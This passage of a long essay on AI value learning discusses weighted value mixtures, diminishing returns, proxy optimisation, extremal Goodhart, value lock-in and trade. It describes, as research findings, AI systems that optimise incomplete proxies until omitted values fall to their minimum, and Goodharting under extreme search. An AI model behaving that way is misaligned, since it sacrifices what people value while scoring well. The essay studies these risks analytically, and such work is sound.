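So the claim that every mixture in Armstrong's range is fine could be true with logarithmic returns, looks doubtful with square-root returns, and is false with linear ones. Even with logarithmic returns, if a planet without wilderness is as bad as extinction by the woman's standards, she should accept up to a 22% risk of extinction to have the whole planet wild. Armstrong thought few people would take such a risk, which suggests that most people's returns diminish even faster or that most people care about both wilderness and cities.

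The woman's share also depends on the number inside the logarithm. If it were 100 instead of 1,000,000, she would get 35%, and if it were 18 or less, she would get nothing.

The two values may also have different returns. Suppose wilderness has the steep logarithmic returns and cities have linear ones, with both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The woman then gets about 60%. If we swap the returns, she gets nothing. A value with little weight is therefore safer when a small amount of resources satisfies most of it than when the same is true of the competing value.

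### A small weight and no weight

With the steep logarithmic returns, wilderness would still get a third of its maximum at a weight of 1 in 10,000, but nothing at a weight of zero. Leaving a value out can therefore be far worse than giving it too little weight, although with linear returns there may be no difference.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to values that a person leaves out of a robot's objective. It describes the world by a list of attributes, and the person's utility rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and because resources are limited, the attributes cannot all be high at once. The person gives the robot a proxy that omits at least one attribute and rises with each one it includes. The robot then keeps changing the world to increase the proxy, as far as resources allow.

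If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled down.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The best feasible result is 5 on each, a total of 20. But the designer tells the system only about revenue and engagement, because they are easier to measure. If no score can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 on each of those two and zero on the others, a total of about 14.1. If the site started with scores of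 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18, using the system would make the result worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns much larger losses. It gives a condition under which a robot optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility down to or below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every utility level, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means no attribute can rise or fall forever without utility dropping below that level. They also prove that the guarantee fails without this condition.

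In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that the theorem doesn't show that optimising a proxy makes things worse. In his example, the world contains happiness and beauty, their sum is what matters, and a machine maximises happiness alone. The world ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better than starting with 2 units of each but worse than starting with 3 of each. The theorem guarantees an arbitrarily bad result only if beauty can fall far below zero. Its condition also excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although optimising a proxy can plainly do harm in those cases too.

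Neth proposes a simpler condition. Suppose some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Then a machine that fully optimises the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they are now. This argument needs only a ranking of worlds, and the ranking may leave some pairs uncompared. Omitting an attribute can therefore be dangerous even without a unique target. If a world without friendship is worse than today's on every admissible valuation, a machine that ignores friendship and optimises hard enough will produce a world that is worse on all of them.

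Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can do better by changing the proxy as the robot works. Neth replies that their method requires the person to measure every attribute at some point and to know how much each one matters, and that someone who could do this would hardly need a proxy. He prefers to stop the machine when things get worse, but acknowledges that people may not notice in time.

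The theorem counts against a mixture whose list of preferences is missing something important. It doesn't count directly against Armstrong's mixture, because that includes both preferences and pleasure.

### When a machine searches further

Even a complete list of values may describe some of them slightly wrongly. The main reason to think this could be disastrous is extremal Goodhart, the form of Goodhart's law that concerns extreme values. As Carlsmith explains it, the right utility function and a slightly wrong one may agree well in familiar conditions, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger range of possible worlds, where the two may no longer agree. If they don't, a world's having the highest possible score on the wrong function is no evidence of its score on the right one. We should then expect that world to be about as good as one picked at random, and a random arrangement of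 matter would probably contain nothing we care about.

Carlsmith doesn't consider this a proof that the function must be exactly right, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* examines cases where the score is the sum of true value and an independent error. If both follow a bell curve, very large errors are so rare that a high score usually comes from moderately large amounts of both. On a bell curve, an outcome at least four standard deviations above average has less than a 1% chance of being five or more above it. If both follow a standard bell curve, a score of 8 is about nine million times likelier to be 4 of each than to be all error. A machine that selects for extreme scores would then also get a lot of true value. But if true value follows a bell curve and errors are occasionally enormous, the very highest scores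 will be almost entirely error.

In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Armstrong argues that a machine can avoid much of the damage if it takes account of its uncertainty and of diminishing returns. He imagines a robot that earns a reward for each turn it spends on one particular square. It thinks there is a 50.1% chance that the square is on its left and a 49.9% chance that it is on its right. The robot's best policy is to go left and stay there forever. Armstrong says that even someone who wanted the robot on the right could have agreed to this policy before learning which side was more likely. She would have had an even chance of getting everything, and a robot that moved back and forth would waste turns in between.

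We object to such results with human values, he thinks, because we know things about those values that the machine doesn't. For example, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both. He concludes that we need not worry too much about Goodhart's law if four conditions hold:

- The machine weighs all the candidate reward functions by their probability instead of maximising the likeliest one.
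- The ideal reward function is among the candidates, and the machine doesn't treat it as unlikely just because it is complicated.
- The machine puts the candidates on comparable scales, so that it doesn't favour whichever can reach the largest numbers.
- The machine knows how quickly the returns to each value diminish.

He expects the second condition to be the hardest to meet.

To illustrate the fourth, Armstrong changes the robot's rewards so that after n turns on a square, another turn there gives a reward of 1 ÷ (log n + 1). Even this mild decline makes the robot return to both squares infinitely often, as long as neither probability is zero. But because the decline is so slow, the robot may not return to the less probable square very often. Suppose the right-hand square has 95% of the weight and a first turn on either square gives a reward of 1. If we ignore discounting and travel time,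 the robot will spend about 66 million turns on the right before a turn on the left is worth more.

Some actions may serve both rewards. Armstrong adds a square that scores 0.7 on the left-hand reward and 0.5 on the right-hand one. When the two rewards are nearly equally probable, this compromise has an expected reward of about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for either extreme, so the robot chooses it. The compromise loses its advantage once the left-hand reward's probability exceeds 62.5%. At 95% to 5%, a machine that adds up linear rewards will reject even quite a good compromise.

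A reader pointed out that exactly how fast returns diminish could be hard to learn, and that functions with slowly diminishing returns might dominate the average. Armstrong suggested rescaling the functions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, noted that the argument assumes the machine can learn nothing more about which reward is right. If it can, it should usually find out before committing. That advice is less useful if the 5% is the weight of a value someone actually holds rather than a probability, because there may be nothing further to find out.

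### If small differences were ruinous

Someone who thinks that slightly wrong values would ruin the future has to explain why this applies to machines' values but not to other people's. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) develops this problem. Yudkowsky thought that a mind without boredom would leave nothing of value. But some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of people living in convincing simulations. If one of them still held this view after reflection and controlled the universe, the result would be about as bad by Yudkowsky's standards as a universe full of paperclips.

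The problem extends beyond unusual friends. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of the San Francisco Bay Area but end on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but they would use unlimited power very differently. People who seem to agree on nearly everything could also diverge. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians, who care about preventing suffering, might prefer a universe with nobody in it. Classical utilitarians might even split into factions over slightly different definitions of perfect pleasure, and each faction would regard the others' universes as almost worthless.

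This reasoning implies that a person could not, by her present standards, trust her future self with the universe, since reading a novel or falling in love might change her values a little. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks many people would do far better with absolute power than a machine that makes paperclips would. But he argues that anyone who agrees with him needs to say which step of the argument fails.

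One possible answer is that people would come to agree if they reflected, which Carlsmith calls a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended in this debate. Another is that people's selfish wants are easy to satisfy, which would leave most resources for wider concerns. Carlsmith asks whether designers could then give machines easily satisfied values too. The planet example supports applying the same reasoning to people and machines. If returns diminish quickly, someone can lose control to a person or machine with quite different weights and still get most of what she wants, as long as none of her values is missing from the new controller's. If returns are linear, losing control to either is unsafe.

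Carlsmith answers that nobody should have that much power. People with different values live together partly because each can resist, bargain or leave. He warns that dividing power is only part of a solution, since a balance of power among machines that are all indifferent to people might leave no people alive.

One reader objected that if adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, which the reader doubted. This comparison is reassuring if newcomers trade and obey laws, but it offers little reassurance if a newcomer can take everything. The reader accepted that AIs might be dangerous if they were warlike or joined forces against humans.

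Katja Grace, a researcher at the organisation AI Impacts, argues that human values form a region and not a point. People already differ in what they value, and we don't usually think the world is lost when somebody else's values influence it. A machine's values might therefore only need to fall in or near that region. Carlsmith quotes her comparison with human faces, which are fragile in the sense that removing the nose ruins them. Programs that learn to generate faces still almost never leave out the nose. Yudkowsky's examples, in which a machine has every human value except one, may be just as unlike the errors that learning systems make.

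The programs in Grace's comparison are designed to produce typical faces. A program searching for the image that scores highest on a face detector might produce something no person would recognise as a face. Her comparison is therefore more reassuring about a machine that stays close to familiar examples than about one that looks for extremes. Carlsmith's argument also raises a difficulty for Grace's region, because two people inside it may disagree so much about the best use of a galaxy that each would consider the other's choice a disaster. Grace can answer that this standard for a good future is absurdly strict, since no actual person could meet it. That is a good reason to doubt the standard, but it doesn't show how much either person would lose.

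### Valuations that are hard to satisfy

Diminishing returns can protect people whose values are neglected, so it matters whether the best ways of valuing the future have diminishing returns. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most do not, at least not in a form that helps these people. They call a way of valuing the future easygoing if many likely futures come close to the best one by its standards, and fussy if very few do.

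The simplest fussy valuations are unbounded and linear, so twice as many resources, used equally well, are worth twice as much. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best use of resources to produce far more value than almost any other, so to achieve most of the possible value, a civilisation would also have to find that use and repeat it nearly everywhere.

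Moorhouse and MacAskill support this with reports of extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky described the seconds before his epileptic fits as worth ten years of his life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the exchange. They also cite a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is thin evidence about what future minds might feel. They add that even someone who is unsure whether the best uses are vastly better than the rest must give that possibility a lot of weight in any average.

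A bounded valuation, which limits how good things can get, may not avoid the problem if the limit applies to the whole universe. Humanity's contribution may be too small to bring the total noticeably nearer to the limit. The valuation would then be almost linear over everything humanity could do, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch.

The limit might instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. The valuation must then combine good and bad things, and the result depends on how they are combined. Suppose n units of good are worth n ÷ (n + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, and n units of bad subtract the same amount.

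| How the valuation counts | 10 goods and 1 bad | 5 goods and no bads |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and bads separately | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| The surplus of goods over bads | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

If goods and bads are counted separately, a single bad can greatly reduce total value. Suppose the common-sense utopia, which fills one solar system, gets more than halfway to the upper limit. If bads count symmetrically, one solar system's worth of suffering gets more than halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation that filled every galaxy with happy people, but left that much suffering scattered among them, would lose more than half of its value.

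Counting only the surplus of good over bad makes a valuation easygoing, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible. A future with a million galaxies of misery and a million of equal happiness would be worth no more than extinction, yet adding the common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly great. If there is no limit on how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future could also outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, so the valuation might favour extinction.

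These are serious problems, but the fussy valuations also have implications that few people accept, and Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that linear ones can seem fanatical. They add that staying neutral between the two kinds is hard. Suppose someone divides her confidence equally among three valuations that put the common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 of the best feasible future. The average is about 0.53, but it depends on treating the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. With this method, that discovery would have cut the linear valuation's influence over choices on Earth to less than a billionth of what it had been, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd. Armstrong's advice to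 put reward functions on comparable scales therefore requires another choice that could change the result enormously.

### What trade could achieve

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether people could still reach a great future if most valuations are this demanding. It argues that they probably won't all come to the same view. People agree on a lot today partly because they have not reflected for long. Similarly, two people who start together and each walk 10 metres in a direction of their choice will still be close, but they may not be after 100 miles. Even two hedonists would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently to want the same future.

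Forethought is more hopeful about trade. If most people want the common-sense utopia and a smaller group wants to maximise total happiness, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade could also work between groups that care about different kinds of planets, want resources at different times, or can share the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might create a society that is both blissful and wise.

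Owning resources is also safer than having a weight in someone else's calculation. Suppose the woman who loves wilderness owned 5% of the new planet instead of relying on a machine that gave her value 5% of the weight. The table shows what share of the maximum she would get before trading with anyone.

| Returns | 5% of the weight | 5% of the land |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 5% |
| Square root | 5% | 22% |
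| Logarithmic | 78% | 78% |

As an owner, she does at least as well in every case, and much better when returns diminish slowly. She could then gain more by trading. If she cares most about mountains and the builders prefer flat land near the coast, she could swap her beaches for a much larger area of mountains. A machine could imitate some of this by maximising the weighted sum of the logarithms of the two scores. With linear returns, it would leave exactly 5% of the planet wild.

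Trade helps least when groups value resources linearly and want the same resources for different purposes. Two groups of hedonists with rival definitions of perfect pleasure might each want every galaxy, and a galaxy arranged for one may be almost worthless to the other. Forethought compares them to people who agree that worship is important but disagree about which god to worship. Either group of hedonists could more easily make a deal with an environmentalist. Unless some use of the galaxies satisfies both groups, each can expect little more than its original share.

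Such valuations may become more common as people get richer. Once people have satisfied their cheaper wants, they will spend the rest of their money on wants whose returns diminish slowly. Those wants may be generous, but someone could also want a thousand more copies of herself, or more galaxies than her neighbour has. Forethought notes that billionaires give away only about 6% of the expected annual return on their wealth. It also thinks the timing of an agreement matters. If people strike a bargain while they are still fairly poor, it might satisfy most of them with things they soon have enough of. If they wait until they are enormously rich, they may all be competing for the same galaxies.

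A person who expects little agreement might decide to seek power for herself, like the person in Carlsmith's essay who trusts only her own values. Forethought argues against this with a calculation. Suppose she has a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if she controlled everything. If she spends her life increasing her power a hundredfold, the future might still be worth only a millionth of that ideal. Forethought thinks she could do more good in a world where many people's values would converge, because there she could slightly improve everyone's chances of a good future. It concludes that she should mostly act as if she lives in that world. This may not persuade someone who is certain that few people's values would converge.

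Deals also require enough people to have something to offer. If a few people hold all the power, many values may have nobody to bargain for them. A majority could also ban things that only a minority cares about. Forethought expects advanced AI to make trade easier by finding deals and enforcing contracts. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential. He now estimates 5–10%, partly because of these arguments.

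### How threats could undo it

People can also use the same bargaining power to make threats. If Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he may wish Alice had never been there. Unlike a normal trade, which leaves both sides better off by their own standards, a threat can make the world worse by Bob's standards without improving anything Alice values for its own sake.

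With logarithmic returns, the woman with 5% of the planet gets 78% of the maximum value from her land. Suppose she also cares about pollution, counts it separately from wilderness, and its harm follows the same steep curve. If someone carries out a threat by polluting 1% of the planet, she loses 67 percentage points and is left with about 12% of the maximum. Rapidly diminishing returns make small amounts of both good and harm matter a lot to her.

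According to Forethought, if people could prevent threats that destroy value, trade might produce a mostly great future by the standards of every type of valuation it considers except the linear ones. If people carry out threats with even a small but meaningful share of resources, such a future looks likely only on the easygoing valuations that count the surplus of goods over bads and don't give bads much extra weight. Forethought says it has not studied threats closely and that little has been published about them, partly because discussing them might make them more likely. It recommends trying hard to prevent them, even if that means sacrificing a lot. It isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented threats, because people willing to make them would lose an advantage. People with scruples may lose out even if nobody carries out a threat, since they are more likely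 to give in to threats than to make their own in return.

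## Comparing such outcomes with life as it is now

A woman hopes that music will one day fill every galaxy, but she gets only one excellent orchestra in her home town. That is almost nothing compared with what she hoped for, but it is a big gain if her town has no orchestra today. So losing a contest over galaxies, which looks terrible compared with the best outcome a person could have had, may look quite different compared with the world she lives in now.

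### Two yardsticks

The scale that Moorhouse and MacAskill use measures a future's share of the best. We can also measure its gain over today. If V(F) is the value of a future F on some valuation, then

share of the best = (V(F) − V(extinction)) ÷ (V(best feasible future) − V(extinction))

gain over today = V(F) − V(today)

The table uses invented numbers for someone who values resources linearly. The common-sense utopia is the rich, free and happy future that fills only one solar system.

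| Outcome | Value | Share of the best | Gain over today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Today | 1 | 0.0000001 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 999 |
| Best feasible future | 10,000,000 | 1 | 9,999,999 |

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse makes the point that a common-sense utopia is a thousand times as good as the world today, even though its value is close to zero as a share of the best possible future. Even our own world with all its harm and pain removed, he says, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. But the joy, freedom and discovery in a common-sense utopia would be "entirely real" and could far exceed all the good that people have achieved so far.

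For any one valuation, the two measures rank futures the same way, because each only rescales V. We can use the share of the best to see how much more could be gained, and the gain over today to see whether people have reason to be glad of what they got.

The share of the best also depends on what else is possible. When astronomers found that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, the utopia's share on this valuation fell to less than a billionth of its earlier figure, although no life in it had changed. The gain over today has the opposite weakness of being a very low standard, since a world exactly like ours but with one less case of measles is an improvement.

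### The world as it is

An estimated 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, or about 13,400 a day, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026). Cheap and proven measures, such as vaccines and skilled care at birth, could have prevented most of these deaths. The annual number has more than halved since 2000, but progress has slowed by more than 60% since 2015.

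The World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people, about one in ten, lived in extreme poverty in 2024, which means on less than $3 a day after adjusting for what money buys in each country. The World Bank's *Poverty* puts the number at 811 million for 2026, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990, but progress has now almost stopped. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, the average consumption of the extreme poor has risen by only 10% since 1990, while the world average has risen by about 70%. That comparison is a little unfair, since anyone who gets above $3 a day leaves the group and no longer raises its average. But the people still in it live on about $1.95 a day, compared with $22 for the average person in the world.

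About 645 million people went hungry in 2025, or 7.8% of humanity. UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026) also reports that 2.69 billion people could not afford a healthy diet.

The World Happiness Report asks people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). Guinness World Records' *Happiest country* lists the 2026 averages, which run from 1.446 in Afghanistan to 7.764 in Finland. According to Gallup's *Happiness Rankings Show Stability and Change*, ratings have risen since 2006–2010 in 79 of 136 countries and fallen in 41. The ladder measures each person's life as a share of the best possible one. If Finns learned tomorrow that people could live for a thousand years in perfect health, they might rate their lives lower even though nothing in them had got worse.

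Farmed animals vastly outnumber the people in these figures. Our World in Data (2024) reports that people kill 2,400 chickens, 47 pigs and 10 cows for meat every second, and that most farmed animals live on factory farms. Fish are harder to count because the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization publishes their weight rather than their number (Our World in Data, *How many animals get slaughtered every day*). Sentient Media reports that people kill 211 to 339 million farmed fish each day. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* cites a 2023 estimate that farms hold 230 billion live shrimps at any time.

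Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, so that the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. On a valuation like theirs, the total value of the world today could even be negative. It would then make no sense to call any future a thousand times as good as today, though the difference in value could still be enormous.

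### Who would call it an improvement

Suppose a machine could end malaria and change nothing else. Amina, a devout woman whose two-year-old son died of malaria, would welcome this, and so would a utilitarian, a socialist, and a conservative who cares about families. People who disagree about the best use of a galaxy would still mostly agree that a child's death from malaria is bad.

The machine then offers the common-sense utopia. Nobody's children die there, but Amina expects her grandchildren to give up the faith. If she thinks their souls matter more than their health, she may prefer the world as it is.

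Moorhouse and MacAskill list what is gravely wrong with the world today according to different moral views. The last column of the table applies their examples to a rich, free future and is partly conjecture.

| View | What is wrong today | What could still be wrong in a rich, free future |
|---|---|---|
| Most religions | Most people follow the wrong faith or none | Even fewer people may believe |
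| Conservative morality | Sex before marriage, falling marriage and birth rates, gambling, drug use | Traditional ways of life may disappear |
| Pro-life ethics | Over 70 million abortions a year | Abortion may remain legal |
| Cosmopolitan ethics | Preventable child deaths, closed borders | Probably little |
| Environmentalism | Climate change, loss of species and ecosystems | People may settle other planets |
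| Socialism | Capitalism, extreme inequality, alienated work | A few people may own the machines |

Someone can hold any of these views without regarding today's world as worse than extinction, and Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim otherwise. A believer doesn't have to reject every rich future either. In the utopia people can choose their own communities, so Amina could live among others who share her faith. Moorhouse describes a person who needs only her own "neck of the woods" to be as she wants it, provided the rest of the future avoids what she finds morally repugnant. A future with many communities could suit such a person very well, but it won't suit Amina if she finds the unbelief of people she never meets repugnant.

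Different harms also interact. People who escape poverty usually eat more meat, so ending poverty alone could be a loss on a valuation that gives great weight to chickens. Closing every factory farm could be a loss on a valuation that gives weight to people's enjoyment of cheap meat but none to animals. A machine that ended poverty and found a cheap meat substitute that tasted as good could improve the world on both valuations.

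So a future can be definitely better than today by one person's standards, meaning better on every valuation that fits her settled judgments, while her neighbour thinks it a disaster. A rich and free future is unlikely to be better by everyone's standards, but most past improvements weren't either, and many people sincerely opposed schooling for girls, for example.

### Where today's values came from

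Someone may accept that a machine could end these harms but still object that its values would be arbitrary, since its designers could have defended others. The values of the present world are also largely accidental, so the objection applies to it too.

Zhang and colleagues found wide differences of values within each of the five countries they studied. Differences between countries are even larger on some questions. The Pew Research Center's *The Global Divide on Homosexuality Persists* (2020) reports that 94% of Swedes and 7% of Nigerians said society should accept homosexuality. In the same survey, 79% of South Koreans under 30 agreed, compared with 23% of those aged 50 or over. Some of that gap may come from ageing, but a single survey cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of when someone was born.

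Politics can shape values too. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) compared East and West Germans after reunification. East Germans were much more likely to want the state to provide for people who were sick, old or out of work, and they estimated that this difference would take one or two generations to disappear. Communism may not explain all of the difference, because the two regions already differed before the war (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann 2020). Still, people's views of what the state owes the unemployed can depend partly on where the Allies drew the occupation zones.

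A more trivial example is the advertising campaign to sell diamond rings in Japan, which the journalist Edward Jay Epstein described in *The Atlantic* in 1982. When the campaign began in 1967, fewer than 5% of engaged women received a diamond ring, and by 1981 about 60% did. A bride in 1981 might have been truly hurt not to get one, although her mother had never thought of wanting one.

Accidents of birthplace, schooling, advertising and politics helped form the values people act on now. Yet we don't think a happy marriage or a good hospital is worthless just because the people who started it could have wanted something else. So if a learned set of values depends partly on arbitrary choices, that alone doesn't show that the resulting future would be bad.

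One reply is that the comparison should make us more troubled by our own values, rather than less troubled by the machine's. The philosopher G. A. Cohen was disturbed to notice that he accepted a distinction in logic because he had studied at Oxford, and would probably have rejected it had he gone to Harvard. But a person who rejects every value with an accidental history will have no values left for judging the machine or anything else.

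Origins do matter when they give us reason to distrust the result. A patient who loses a fair lottery for a kidney has less to complain about than one who loses because the surgeon gave it to his own cousin, though the same person might have received it either way. If a company settles the open questions in people's values to suit its shareholders, people can complain that it favoured itself, and the fact that accidents of upbringing shape everyone's values doesn't answer that complaint.

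### One choice instead of many

A stronger objection is that present values are arbitrary too, but in a different way, because no single influence settles everything and somebody is usually trying to undo whatever the last one did. A powerful AI might make one choice for everybody and lock it in. A preacher's daughter, by contrast, hears her father on Sunday, her biology teacher on Monday and her friends every day. She can move to a city and change her mind, then move home and change it back. Countries can also reverse their choices, as the United States did when it banned alcohol in 1920 and allowed it again in 1933.

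Some outcomes are already hard or impossible to reverse. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, many languages and religions have died out, and nobody can have a second childhood with different parents. But no society has yet been able to permanently set the values of all later ones. A machine that could do this would be dangerous in a new way, even if its values were no more arbitrary than ours.

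Defenders of value learning can reply that the chosen values may include revisability. The machine would act on its best account of what people want while keeping open their power to change it. How much this helps depends on how people use the power. Suppose a machine has an 80% chance of starting with good values. If they are permanent, the future has an 80% chance of being good. If each generation can revise them, let c be the chance that a generation with bad values corrects them, and d the chance that a generation with good values spoils them. Over the long run, the share of generations with good values is

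c ÷ (c + d)

With c at 50% and d at 5%, this is about 91%, so revisability is better. If d rises to 20%, it falls to about 71%, and permanence is safer. "Good" means good on one particular valuation, so people with different values will disagree about which revisions are corrections.

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a society might preserve the values of the early twenty-first century and miss a vast amount of moral progress, or that its values might drift into worthlessness. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse adds that people disagree about what would be worth preserving. Some think a great future must be recognisably human, and that a world run by AI successors might seem empty even if those successors reflected carefully and did nothing morally offensive. Others think a great future must differ radically from today, perhaps in the kind of beings who live in it, and for them a permanent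 guarantee of human values could be a disaster.

Revisability is also hard to build in. If it is one term in a weighted sum of goods, a machine can trade it away for enough of the others, so a rule that the machine may not break seems safer. But some rule must also stop the next generation from using its freedom to end everyone else's. Germany's constitution allows amendments but forbids any that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. A machine's designers would likewise have to make a few things permanent, and people may disagree about which.

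A right of revision can't undo everything either. It can't bring back an extinct species, and it is of little use to people whom a machine has made too contented to want it. But it would still rule out the worst kind of arbitrary choice, where a designer's guess about an open question binds people who have since answered it differently.

### Why better than now may not be enough

Suppose a family is living in a school gymnasium after a flood, and a landlord offers them a dry, pleasant flat if they sign a sixty-year lease tonight. The flat is definitely better than the gymnasium, but that is a poor reason to sign if they could see ten more flats next week. Similarly, the fact that a future would be much better than today does not justify settling for it before people have looked at the alternatives.

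Waiting also does harm. About 400,000 children under five die each month, mostly from preventable causes, so a month's delay in preventing those deaths means that more than 200,000 more children die. How much weight these deaths should get against the long-run future depends on what one values. Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, because galaxies last for billions. For someone who cares mainly about people already alive, a delay of even fifty years would lose most of what matters.

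We can often address urgent harms without making permanent choices, though. People can vaccinate a child without first deciding what to do with distant galaxies. The family could take the flat on a monthly lease. A machine could help to end malaria, hunger and factory farming while leaving open whether people should ever settle other stars.

The choice is harder when safety and ambition conflict, as they do in the gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction. Measured by share of the best, that gamble beats a guarantee of many wonderful futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare a safety-focused option with an upside-focused one:

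- The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction.
- The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

The table scores these options on the three valuations that Moorhouse and MacAskill use for illustration. It counts eutopia as 0.9 and treats dystopia as the worst feasible future. The last column assumes that today is better than extinction and worse than the utopia.

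| Option | No limit on value | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only | Chance of improving on today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100% |
| 60–40 gamble | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 60% |
| Safety-focused | 0.045 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 95% |
| Upside-focused | 0.53 | 0.53 | −999 | 70% |

The 60–40 gamble is thousands of times better than the guaranteed utopia on one valuation and clearly worse on the other two, so neither is definitely better. If we average the three scores, the gamble is slightly ahead, at 0.54 against 0.533.

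Measuring value against a familiar improvement instead of against the best future can favour the gamble over caution. Suppose all three valuations agree that the step from extinction to common-sense utopia is worth 1. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the valuation without limits and 1.25 on the others, and the gamble's average score rises to about 1,800. The cautious choice comes from caring how likely people are to end up better off than now, which no average measures. It is reasonable to care about this when everybody's life is at stake and most people have never agreed to the bet.

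A reader in the discussion thread questioned whether people should aim for a near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill had compared reaching one to sailing to an island. The reader accepted that the island is small but preferred to think of society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, and wanted to improve the ship. According to the essays, people who aim for the island will probably miss it, so the reader suggested looking for a place that is very good, easy to reach and hard to lose. The reader cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, whose *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) criticises political thinking guided by the ideal of a perfect society.

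Moorhouse agreed that a strategy for maximising the chance of a great future could do harm, for instance by concentrating power and hoping that whoever held it chose well. He had meant maximising that chance as a rule of thumb for finding actions with good expected results, and he didn't claim that the action with the best expected result is always right. He hoped that aiming for a great future and making ordinary futures better would involve much the same actions in practice, and he said that both seem to count against concentrating power.

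The reader answered with a problem that Gaus calls "The Choice". Gaus pictures possible societies as points on a landscape, where higher points are more just. If the landscape is rugged, climbing the nearest hill may take people away from the highest mountain. Gaus also argues that we know much less about societies very unlike our own. People must therefore choose between a certain but modest improvement nearby and heading for a mountain that may not be where they think it is.

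With powerful AI, this choice could take a form that Moorhouse's hope doesn't cover. The fastest way to end malaria and hunger might be to let one AI system run the world's clinics, farms and ports. Child deaths could fall within a year, but doing so would also give the system enough control to make its values very hard to revise. Vaccinating children through thousands of separate clinics would be slower, and some children who could have been saved would die, but people would keep the power to change course.
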